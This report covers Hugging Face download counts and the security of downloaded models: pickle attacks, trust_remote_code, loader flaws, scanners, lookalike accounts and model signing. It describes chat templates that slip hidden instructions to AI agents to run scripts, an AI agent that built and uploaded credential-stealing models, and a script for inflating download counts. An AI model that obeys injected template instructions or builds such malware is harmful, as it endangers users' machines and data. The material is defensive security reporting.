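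Outsiders have made similar lists for Hugging Face. *Artifacts Hub*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026. It shows downloads next to a test score from the firm Artificial Analysis. Its "relative adoption" figure compares a model's early downloads with a baseline, so new models aren't measured against totals that older ones built up over years. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 had 410,100 downloads soon after its release, and its relative adoption figure after seven days was 3.39 times the baseline.

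### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face's server measures a model's downloads by counting only requests for certain "query files", according to *Models Download Stats*. One model can have a dozen files, so counting them all would exaggerate its use. By default, the query files are config.json and three similar settings files. Every request for these files counts, including a HEAD request, which retrieves information about a file without downloading it.

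Some libraries have their own rules for counting downloads. For NVIDIA's NeMo library, the server counts files ending in ".nemo". The server also counts every GGUF file, since most people download only one per repository. Cloning a repository with 12 GGUF files therefore adds 12 downloads.

A Hugging Face model can show zero downloads even when people are using it. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher found that downloads registered only after adding a dummy config.yaml unrelated to the model. According to an answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, downloads also go uncounted when custom code fetches only the weights, because it never requests the query file that Hugging Face uses to count them.

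Download counts can also overstate use. In the thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak reported about 11 downloads of a private model after only uploading it and viewing its page. A reply confirmed that the site's own hosted inference had loaded the model in the background and raised the counter. The thread is undated, and Hugging Face may have corrected this since.

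Local caches distort the download count in both directions. If transformers requests config.json to check whether a cached model has a newer commit, the request counts as a download even though no weights are transferred. A program that specifies a full commit hash doesn't need to make this request. A company that copies a model into its internal registry may add only one download, even if thousands of employees use the model.

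The download count on a model's page covers roughly the last 30 days. Hugging Face also keeps an all-time count, and its *Publisher Analytics* describes a dashboard where paying organisations can switch between the two. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users report seeing the all-time count fall from one day to the next. A running total can't fall, so Hugging Face presumably revises the count, but the users could not tell why.

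Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all files fetched from one internet address within five minutes count as a single download. The documentation for models describes no such grouping, which makes a large difference to how downloads by automated software tests are counted.

Suppose that a company tests its software 100 times a day. Each test run starts ten jobs at once on clean machines that share an internet address, and each job loads model A. Meanwhile, 5,000 people download model B once each. After 30 days the counts are:

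Model A: 100 × 10 × 30 = 30,000 downloads

Model B: 5,000 × 1 = 5,000 downloads

Model A looks six times as popular, although only one company uses it. Under the dataset rule, the ten jobs in each run would count once:

Model A: 100 × 30 = 3,000 downloads

Model B would now be ahead. The dataset rule is also flawed, because it could count a class of students as one person if they load a model at the same moment on a university network.

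### How engineers choose

The best account of how people choose models is still the interview study by Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023). Their 12 interviewees followed much the same steps. They first decided whether an existing model could do the job. Then they picked a design and a model, tested it on their own task, and deployed it if it performed well enough.

Almost all of them used popularity to make a shortlist. One said that a model with "lots of downloads" was a good place to start, and another thought that popular models tended to be better maintained. Many preferred models from companies such as Google and Meta, whose training data they expected to be cleaner. They then downloaded a few candidates, fine-tuned them and compared the results. Some cared little about maintenance, since they were going to retrain the model anyway.

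Ten of the 12 complained of missing information, for example about datasets, licences or robustness. Nine had found gaps between a model's claimed and actual performance. Two of them had sometimes followed the publisher's steps, down to the same hardware, and still got different results. Three mentioned security or privacy risks, including models trained with malicious intent.

Only one interviewee had trouble finding a model, but the interviewees were experienced publishers and Hugging Face was far smaller then. González and colleagues argue that practitioners still struggle to find models suited to their tasks, whereas few model users in the 2026 survey by Ajibode and colleagues found choosing hard. Both may be right, because picking a famous general-purpose model is easy but finding one for an unusual task can take days.

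Publicity also affects what people try. Remyx AI's *Making Your Weights Great* describes how the company's model SpaceQwen passed 30,000 downloads in a weekend, just after the company announced a different model, SpaceThinker, which had better results and documentation. SpaceQwen's downloads jumped again when the company posted an unrelated meme. Remyx AI had previously linked popularity to good documentation but revised that view after these jumps. This is one company's experience, and Remyx AI couldn't see who or what was behind the download requests.

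### Which models people download

Downloads are extremely concentrated, in both all-time and recent figures. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* covers publishers. For individual models, the sources are Hugging Face's own reports, one of which The AI Wire summarises in *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and Friedman's snapshot in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*.

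| Source | Period | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | All time | Top 200 models: 49.6% |
| The AI Wire, on Hugging Face's summer 2026 report | All time | Top 1.5% of models: 99.2% |
| *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities* | Apparently all time | Top 50 publishers: 80.2% |
| Friedman, July 2026 | Apparently the last 30 days | Top 10 models: 24.8%; top 100: 53.4% |

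Friedman's percentages are shares of the downloads of the 3,000 most popular models, so the shares of all downloads would be slightly lower.

In Hugging Face's spring report, about half of all models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, but in its summer report, 85.6% did. New uploads alone can't explain the increase. The site grew from about 2 million models to 2.96 million, so even if none of the new ones had reached 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about two thirds. The reports probably counted downloads or models differently.

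Most downloads go to small, old models. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. According to The AI Wire, programs and people requested all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022, and none date from 2026.

Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%, according to Hugging Face's spring report, which draws on *Economies of Open Intelligence* by Longpre and colleagues (2025).

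China now leads other countries in model downloads. Its models had passed American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models. In Hugging Face's spring report, Chinese models account for 41% of downloads over the previous year, and models from individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads over four years. The 41% probably excludes models without a country, because if both figures had the same base, all other countries combined would have only about 9%.

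Much of China's lead comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. In December 2025, five of them had more downloads than all the models that Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA and three Chinese companies combined. In August 2026, Alibaba announced 3 billion Qwen downloads, while Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion. Both numbers could be correct if Alibaba counted all years or several sites, since Hugging Face's number covers only downloads from its own site in 2026 and Alibaba also distributes models through ModelScope. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* instead treats the difference as exaggeration by Alibaba.

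### Popularity as a sign of quality and safety

A high download count is decent evidence that a model runs. In *All models on Hugging Face, sorted by downloads*, the programmer Willison (2023) recommended sorting by downloads as a rough way to find the models that are easiest to get working on one's own computer. A widely used model also has more people to report a broken file or answer a question.

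A high download count is weak evidence that a model is the best available. Once developers have built a model into their software, each installation and test run adds to the model's count, even if better models have come out since. Hugging Face acknowledges in its spring report that automated systems inflate the counts of small models in particular.

Likes have the opposite bias, towards new models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B got more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record according to Hugging Face's fall 2026 report. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 5,156 likes after several years, or about one for every 300,000 downloads it received in seven months of 2026. Only one model was in the top 25 by both measures, so users who sort by likes see almost entirely different models at the top from those who sort by downloads. Neither ranking takes account of the user's task.

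Popularity doesn't guarantee documentation either. Jiang and colleagues found that SpanBERT-large-cased, a language model, had no model card in 2022, even though it was the ninth most-downloaded model on Hugging Face, with 6.9 million downloads a month. Nearly all of the most popular models now have cards, but Chae and colleagues found that more downloads don't mean more safety information among these models.

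Publishers could also inflate the figures on purpose. AI World, which publishes statistics on open models, warns that the public counts include repeated downloads by the same user, some of whom may be trying to boost a model. It names no culprits, and nobody seems to have measured how common this is. It would be cheap, though. A script that sent one HEAD request per second for 30 days would make:

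60 × 60 × 24 × 30 = 2,592,000 requests

Unless Hugging Face filtered them out, these requests would count as about 2.6 million downloads without transferring any weights.

Even an accurate download count is weak evidence that a model is safe. Users quickly notice a model that crashes or produces nonsense, but they are far less likely to notice one that misbehaves only when its input contains a rare phrase. A million people can download such a model without any of them testing for it.

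## Can a downloaded model run harmful code, and do the hubs catch it?

A downloaded model can run harmful code on the user's computer, and Hugging Face's scanners catch only some of the models that do. The weights are just numbers, so the harmful code is in other parts of the download, such as instructions inside the weights file, Python files in the repository or a chat template. Faults in the software that loads the model can also let harmful code run.

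### Pickle

Pickle can save almost any Python object, which makes it convenient for storing models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them in order as it opens the file. For one block of weights, they might be:

1. Import the PyTorch function that builds a tensor.
2. Put the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers on a stack, a pile of values waiting for use.
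3. Call the function with those values.
4. Store the result under the name "layer1.weight".

Step 1 is dangerous because it can import almost any function installed on the computer. An attacker can write a file that imports a function for running operating-system commands and uses it to run a command of their choice. The same file can then rebuild a working model, so the user may notice nothing. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a pickle file can also alter objects already in Python's memory, which allows less direct attacks.

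Many publishers have moved to safer formats, but pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). One of these repositories, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month, and NVIDIA and IBM had published others. A user who refused every pickle file would lose some well-known and harmless models.

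### Safetensors and GGUF

Hugging Face developed safetensors as a format with nothing to execute. A file starts with a number that gives the length of the header. Then come the header itself, in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), and the raw weights. A tiny file with a single 2-by-3 tensor could contain:

```
8 bytes     the number 66 (the length of the header)
66 bytes    {"embedding":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}
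12 bytes    the six weights
```

BF16 is a 16-bit number format, so the weights take up 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 bytes, from position 0 to 12. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The file format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. According to Düzgün, the loader also rejects a file if its tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't attach a program to the end.

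A GGUF file has a header, a table of metadata (usually including the chat template), a table of tensors, some padding and then the weights. Opening a GGUF file doesn't run code from it either, but the format is less strict about extra data. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts that the tables point to and ignore anything after the last tensor, so an attacker can hide a program there. The hidden program does nothing until somebody extracts and starts it, but it reaches the user's disk without any warning.

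A malformed safetensors or GGUF file could still exploit a bug in the software that reads it. The same is true of images and most other files.

### The weights_only setting

PyTorch's torch.load function opens pickle files, and its weights_only setting restricts what they can do. With the setting on, PyTorch uses its own pickle reader, which allows only a short list of functions and classes needed to rebuild weights. If a file refers to any other function or class, loading stops with an error. The setting was off by default until version 2.6, released in January 2025.

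But some harmless models need functions that aren't on the list. PickleBall, a research tool, tries to solve this by working out a separate list for each machine-learning library. In its test, it blocked all 84 files labelled malicious but refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones, including 36 YOLO object detectors. A user whose model won't load can approve the missing function, choose another model or turn the setting off, which is the easiest option but brings back the full risk.

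The setting also protects only people who load models through PyTorch. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Only nine were in PyTorch's formats. Most of the others were plain pickle files or used joblib, a pickle-based format common for scikit-learn models, so weights_only would not have applied to them.

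### The trust_remote_code setting

The trust_remote_code setting allows the transformers library to run Python files from a model's repository. These files have all the permissions of the user's own program, so they can read documents, copy passwords stored on the machine and send them over the internet.

The setting is a choice between everything and nothing. It doesn't limit what the code may do, and a user who wants a model with custom code usually has to turn it on. Reading the Python files first helps only if the user also specifies the commit hash, because otherwise the publisher can replace the files before the next download. (PyTorch Hub's trust_repo setting has the same weakness.)

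Some repositories contain harmful scripts that the user has to start separately. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *malware found in trending hugging face repository open oss privacy filter* reports that the repository's malware took screenshots and copied browser data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Checking the format of the weights would not have revealed the malware.

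### Faults in the loading libraries

A fault in the library can let a stranger's code run even if the user avoids pickle and leaves trust_remote_code off. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported one such flaw on 5 June. In July, the security company Zafran published a more detailed report, which concerned diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month.

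Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so an attacker could bypass the check if the two steps read different content. In one case, the loader accepted a file that the check had overlooked. In another, the publisher could change the repository between two of the library's requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. An attacker would be unlikely to catch a particular user in that gap, but some downloads of a popular model would fall into it by chance. In a further variant, loading a model from a local copy skipped the check.

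All of these worked regardless of the weights' format. Specifying a full commit hash should have closed the 0.3-second gap by making both requests return the same commit. It would not have helped against the overlooked file, which could already have been in that commit.

Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face fixed them on 1 May in diffusers 0.38.0. The library now makes the check when it loads the code. Programs that use older versions of diffusers remain exposed. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers and said Hugging Face had acknowledged it.

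### Chat templates

A chat template is a very limited program. llama.cpp and similar software run it in an engine that can't reach the operating system. Transformers runs templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks attempts to break out. Some servers, however, use the ordinary Jinja engine without a sandbox.

A chat template can do harm without escaping its sandbox, because it writes part of the text that the model reads and can add an instruction that never appears in the chat window. If the model only answers questions, the instruction might make it recommend a particular website. If the model is an agent with permission to run commands, the instruction might make it download and start a program. The template can also add the instruction only when a certain phrase appears, so the model behaves normally in most tests.

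Düzgün credits the security company Pillar Security with demonstrating hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. In 2026, Fogel and colleagues tested the method on 18 models and four programs that run them. Templates in safetensors repositories can also carry hidden instructions, because they are in a separate text file that the format doesn't control. Templates, unlike weights, are short enough to read, but Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* argues that most people who run models have little idea what the template adds to their prompts.

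### The Malspark scan

Düzgün's scan for the security project Malspark on 26 November 2026 is the largest published search for attacks of this kind. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it covered 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 had GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. Düzgün found five malicious repositories from two accounts. The repositories had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

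| Account | Repositories | Downloads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A hidden Windows program, and a template that made the model ask users to start it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that ordered AI agents to download and run a script |

All five were advertised as "uncensored", meaning they refuse fewer requests. Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had an 11.47 MB program after the weights that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November Mir2k rewrote them to make the model begin every answer with a command that, if the user ran it, would unpack and start the hidden program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before that date contain the program but not the instruction to give the command.

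A user who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. Specifying that version's commit hash would have kept it in place, and the model would never have displayed the command. This is an unusually clear case where fixing the revision would have stopped an attack, though the hidden program would still have been on the disk.

The timdedid templates added text that looked like a system instruction whenever a very common phrase appeared in the user's message. They needed no hidden program, but they could do damage only if the model was running as an agent with access to a command line.

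The figure of "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is almost certainly too high. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and automated programs fetch new models quickly. When Ali and Case found another malicious model within an hour of its upload, it already had 126 downloads. Mir2k's program also runs only on Windows, and the user has to run the command. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

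Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A timdedid model was still available that day from Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen compared the SHA-256 hashes and found that it was identical to a file in the scan.

Among repositories with GGUF files, the rate was:

226,310 ÷ 5 = 45,262

That is about 1 in 45,000. It is a minimum, because the scan could have missed attacks in several ways:

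- It looked for harmful templates and hidden data in GGUF files. It was not a search for malicious pickle files or Python code.
- It covered public repositories that were online on one day. Private repositories, models that Hugging Face had already removed and later edits were outside it.
- A template with a subtle instruction, such as one to recommend a certain product, is hard to tell from an ordinary one.
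- If an attacker has trained the harmful behaviour into the weights, the file looks normal.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

Two days before the Malspark scan, the security company JFrog reported a different attack in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the models. The agent, ARTEX, is designed to attack computer systems and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

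On 24 November the agent's account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. Anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code=True would have run a program that collected passwords and access keys from the machine and saved them to a Hugging Face repository belonging to the attacker. A company monitoring its network would have seen what looked much like an ordinary upload to Hugging Face.

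The repository also had the same program in two pickle files, and its chat template was written to break out of the template engine. PyTorch 2.6 or later would have blocked the pickle files by default, and transformers' sandbox would have stopped the template. Neither protection applies to Python files that the user has agreed to run.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine as a test. It stole the agent's OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks and published them on Hugging Face, which is how JFrog learned so much about the operation. The list showed that the agent was also running a phishing server.

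The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how software loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published another with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for this one. All the harmful code was in Python files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case is small, but in one afternoon the agent went from a model that several defences could stop to one that triggered no warning.

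### How Hugging Face scans uploads

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. ClamAV, an ordinary antivirus program, looks for known malware. PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file imports and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face also shows results from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. A file's final label is the most severe one that any scanner gives it, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

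This rule makes it less likely that a harmful file will pass, but a mistake by any one scanner is enough to flag a harmless file. The same paper tested models for Keras, another machine-learning library, with a "Lambda" layer, which can hold the publisher's own Python code. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners flagged the layer even when the code was harmless, and JFrog's labelled it "unsafe".

Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels for the pickle-based files in their sample of popular repositories:

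| Label | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
| Unsafe | 21 |
| No result, but pickle-based | 685 |

They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Most were YOLO models that use a common Python function for looking up part of an object. Attackers can use the same function, so a scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish harmless uses from malicious ones. The 685 files without a result were also harmless, but users could not have known this from the label. About a third of the scanned files were marked "caution", so many users probably ignore that label.

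Hugging Face can flag a model as unsafe without blocking downloads. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that collected information about the user's computer and sent it to outside servers. As of 5 May, Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. The warning appears on the model's page, which programs don't open when they download the model.

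Hugging Face disables harmful repositories when somebody reports them, usually within a day or two. The delay before anyone notices is a bigger problem. Ali and Case found a model, uploaded on 27 March 2026, that opened a connection that let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. After three days, none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it, and it had 108 downloads. Its page described a language model with about 300 MB of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 kB. In this case, comparing the two sizes would have raised suspicion.

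The other hubs depend less on scanning. NVIDIA chooses what goes into NGC, and PyTorch Hub leaves the decision to the user. Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle and found no malicious ones. At Hugging Face's rate, they would have expected about 16:

40,000 × 41 ÷ 105,000 ≈ 16

The difference is too large to be chance. Attackers, and researchers who upload test attacks, seem to concentrate on the biggest hub.

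### How accurate the scanners are

Most scanners are static, meaning they examine a file without running it. Ali and Case built a dynamic scanner, ModelShield, which loads a model in an isolated environment, runs it on made-up input and monitors its system calls. They tested five tools on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones from the PickleBall study, then on the 41 malicious models they had found on Hugging Face.

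| Scanner | Malicious test files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Malicious models on Hugging Face caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) | 23 (56%) |
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) | 12 (29%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) | 38 (93%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) | 33 (80%) |
| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 0 | 41 (100%) |

The last column is biased toward ModelShield because it covers only the 41 models that ModelShield itself found. It is still informative about PickleScan, which did much worse on these models than on the test files. Some called functions that were missing from PickleScan's list, and others were in formats it couldn't read.

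ModelShield missed 37 of the test files. In 23 of them, the code ran but only did something harmless, such as printing a message to prove that an attack was possible. Others needed Windows or software that wasn't installed, or were broken, and one had no harmful code. So the 56% detection rate understates how well ModelShield detects real attacks. An attacker could still write code that waits for a certain date or input and does nothing during the scan.

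Scanners that rely on lists of dangerous functions can miss attacks because Python has many ways to do the same thing. ReversingLabs, a security company, cites research by another firm, Checkmarx, that found functions attackers could use missing from PickleScan's list. In February 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that evaded PickleScan with deliberately damaged pickle files. For one of them, Hugging Face's results showed that Protect AI and ClamAV had found no problem and that PickleScan had not recognised the file as a pickle. Ali and Case later tried 29 disguised attacks from published research. PickleScan caught 14, and ModelAudit, the best of the static tools, caught 19. ModelShield caught all 29 because the disguises changed how the code was delivered but not what it did.

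Qin and colleagues got different results on their own collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 6% in the other test. This is partly because the collection is probably harder than a typical sample, since it includes the 21 harmless files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and the 685 for which it had no result. Fickling caught only 2 of 84 malicious files in one test but missed just 1.2% in the other. Because results vary this much, a single published accuracy figure for a scanner means little without a description of the files and settings used.

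DITTO, the tool that Qin and colleagues built, tries to judge what a function is for. It follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then gives a summary of them to a language model, which decides whether they look like normal loading. DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and flagged an average of seven harmless ones (0.7%). But with OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano as the language model, it missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no damage. An attacker could also hide text in the file to try to influence the language model. DITTO resisted one simple attempt, but that is weak evidence that it would resist others.

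### Why most warnings are false

Test collections contain a far higher proportion of malicious files than a hub does, so Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, but only eight were malicious. The other 557 (98.6% of those flagged) were false alarms.

The Malspark figures show why this happens even with a very good scanner. Suppose that a scanner catches all five malicious GGUF repositories and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others:

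226,305 × 0.001 ≈ 226 false alarms

Only 5 of the 231 alarms (2.2%) would be real. The table repeats the calculation with other rates. The two highest rates come from tests on pickle files, so they are only illustrations here.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (PickleScan, in Ali and Case's test) | About 14,400 | 0.03% |
| 0.7% (DITTO) | About 1,600 | 0.3% |
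| 0.1% | 226 | 2.2% |
| 0.0022% | 5 | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 45,000 harmless repositories. No published test of these scanners is large enough to show a false-alarm rate that low. ModelShield flagged none of 252 harmless files, but a tool that wrongly flags 1% of harmless files would have about an 8% chance of flagging none in a test of that size.

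The proportion of malicious models is uncertain. Ali and Case's 41 in 105,000 is about 1 in 2,600, far above Malspark's 1 in 45,000, but they describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. Counting only those two gives 1 in 52,500, which is close to Malspark's rate. The agreement may be partly luck, since the counts are tiny and the scans looked for different things.

The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is about 1.3% of the models, nearly 600 times the Malspark rate. Given the scanners' results on the 10,000-model sample, most of the 51,700 are probably harmless models that use functions an attacker could also use.

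False alarms help explain why a hub might warn about flagged files instead of blocking them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, automatic blocking would take down 226 harmless GGUF repositories to stop five harmful ones. Human review is more practical. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, one person could review all 231 in about a week. At DITTO's false-alarm rate, the review would take nearly seven weeks, and the work would continue as people uploaded and edited models.

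Adding a second scanner reduces false alarms only if it makes different mistakes. PickleScan and ModelScan wrongly flagged the same 16 files in Ali and Case's test, so requiring both to agree would not have removed any of those false alarms. Running the flagged models in isolation, as ModelShield does, is a more independent check. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, so it could check the 565 flagged models in about two hours, and it detected five of the eight malicious ones. It would be much less useful against Mir2k's models, which only display a command and leave the user to run it.

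## How can a user check who published a model and whether it was altered?

Scanners look for harmful code regardless of who uploaded the model. A user may also want to check three separate things: whether the file arrived intact, whether the named publisher released it, and whether the model behaves as described.

Four common checks help a user establish who published a model and whether it was altered. A checksum is a hash that the user compares with the one listed by the publisher or hub. A commit hash identifies one state of a repository. A verified account is one that the hub or the publisher's own website confirms belongs to the publisher. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key could have produced for those files.

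| Check | Does it show that the file arrived intact? | Does it show who released the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Yes, if the listed hash is genuine | No |
| Commit hash | Partly: it fixes which files the hub should send, but the user has to hash them to detect damage | No |
| Verified account | No | Usually, unless an intruder has got into the account |
| Signature | Yes | Yes, if the user knows whose signature to expect |

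None of the four answers the third question, which requires testing the model. A matching hash can even confirm that a file is harmful. Cornelißen found the timdedid model on Ollama without needing to download it, because Ollama's list of the model's files included the hash.

A genuine account can also be shared by many people. Jiang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that any member with write permission in a Hugging Face organisation could change all of its models, so an attacker might need only one such member's password.

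### Lookalike accounts and fake models

The part of a Hugging Face model's name before the slash is the account name, which is unique. An attacker can still register a similar name, or the exact name of a well-known organisation that has no account yet. For example, "meta-llama" with two capital I's in place of the double l looks the same in many fonts. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* calls registering such names namesquatting and notes that attackers had already done it on PyPI and npm.

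Some attackers don't use a convincing account name. In September 2026, one began uploading fake versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 of these repositories under seven accounts. The attacker disguised them as small test models for people who run models on GPU servers. If the user had turned on trust_remote_code, the attacker's program started before any weights loaded.

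The most popular fake, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model at all. Its script made the server mine cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised the mining program as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warns that the download count isn't the number of infected servers. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which also suggests that far fewer servers were infected.

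Hugging Face's scanners did not detect the threat. Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope then removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By the time of the report, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy was still available under another account.

A user could have spotted the problem from the account name, because Alibaba publishes these models under the name Qwen. But many people upload adapted copies of other people's models to the site, so an unfamiliar account isn't suspicious in itself. Copying the model's full name from the publisher's own website is safer than picking a search result.

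### Deleted and transferred accounts

A user who has the right model name can still get a stranger's model if the original publisher has deleted its Hugging Face account. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report that a deleted account's name became available again, so anyone could register it and create a model under the old address.

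If a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, programs that load its models stop working, which at least warns users. There may be no warning if the publisher first transfers the models to a new account, as a company might after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one. If the publisher then deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and upload a model at the old address. The attacker's repository takes precedence over the redirect, so the programs load it without interruption.

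Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models marked as verified whose publishers no longer had accounts. They registered one of the names and uploaded a model that connected back to their own computer. Deploying it through Vertex AI gave them access to the container it ran in, though that container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects, and several models on Kaggle, that referred to names an attacker could register.

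Saraf and Balassiano reported the risk to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publisher accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. This leaves a gap of up to a day, and the scan may miss a name that an attacker has already registered, since the account exists again. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face but report no specific fix by either. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed.

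Users can protect themselves by specifying a full commit hash. The attacker's repository wouldn't contain the original commit, so the program would stop with an error. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a copy of important models in private storage and searching code for old names, including in comments and default settings. Hugging Face could remove the risk by permanently retiring the names of deleted accounts, though this would leave some good names unused.

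### How model signing works

A signature lets users check a model without relying on the name or the hub. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a signing program, which *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes as suitable for any model format or size. The program's file format became a specification in June, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

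Take a toy model with two files. The file config.txt contains only the character 0, and weights.txt contains only the character 1. Signing and verifying it takes five steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of each file, here with SHA-256.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest:

```
config.txt
5feceb66ffc86f38d952786c6d696c79c2dbc239dd4e91b46729d73a27fb57e9

weights.txt
6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
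```

3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
4. It saves the manifest and signature together in a small file, which the publisher uploads alongside the model. The model's own files don't change.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

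Now suppose that somebody changes the single byte in weights.txt from 1 to 2. Its hash becomes:

```
d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35
```

This doesn't match the manifest, so verification fails, even though config.txt is still correct. With a 16 GB model the hashes would be the same length, and one changed byte would have the same effect. An attacker could try to cover up the change, but each attempt fails at a different point:

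| What the attacker replaces | Why verification fails |
|---|---|
| The weights | Their hash isn't in the manifest |
| The weights and the manifest | The publisher's signature doesn't match the new manifest |
| The weights, the manifest and the signature | The new signature isn't from the publisher's key |

Verification can also detect missing files. In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a signed copy of IBM's Granite model passes verification, then fails after the user deletes config.json. Red Hat explains that the publisher signs the whole list of files because, if each file had its own signature, someone could combine files from different versions and every one would still pass.

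### Private keys and short-lived certificates

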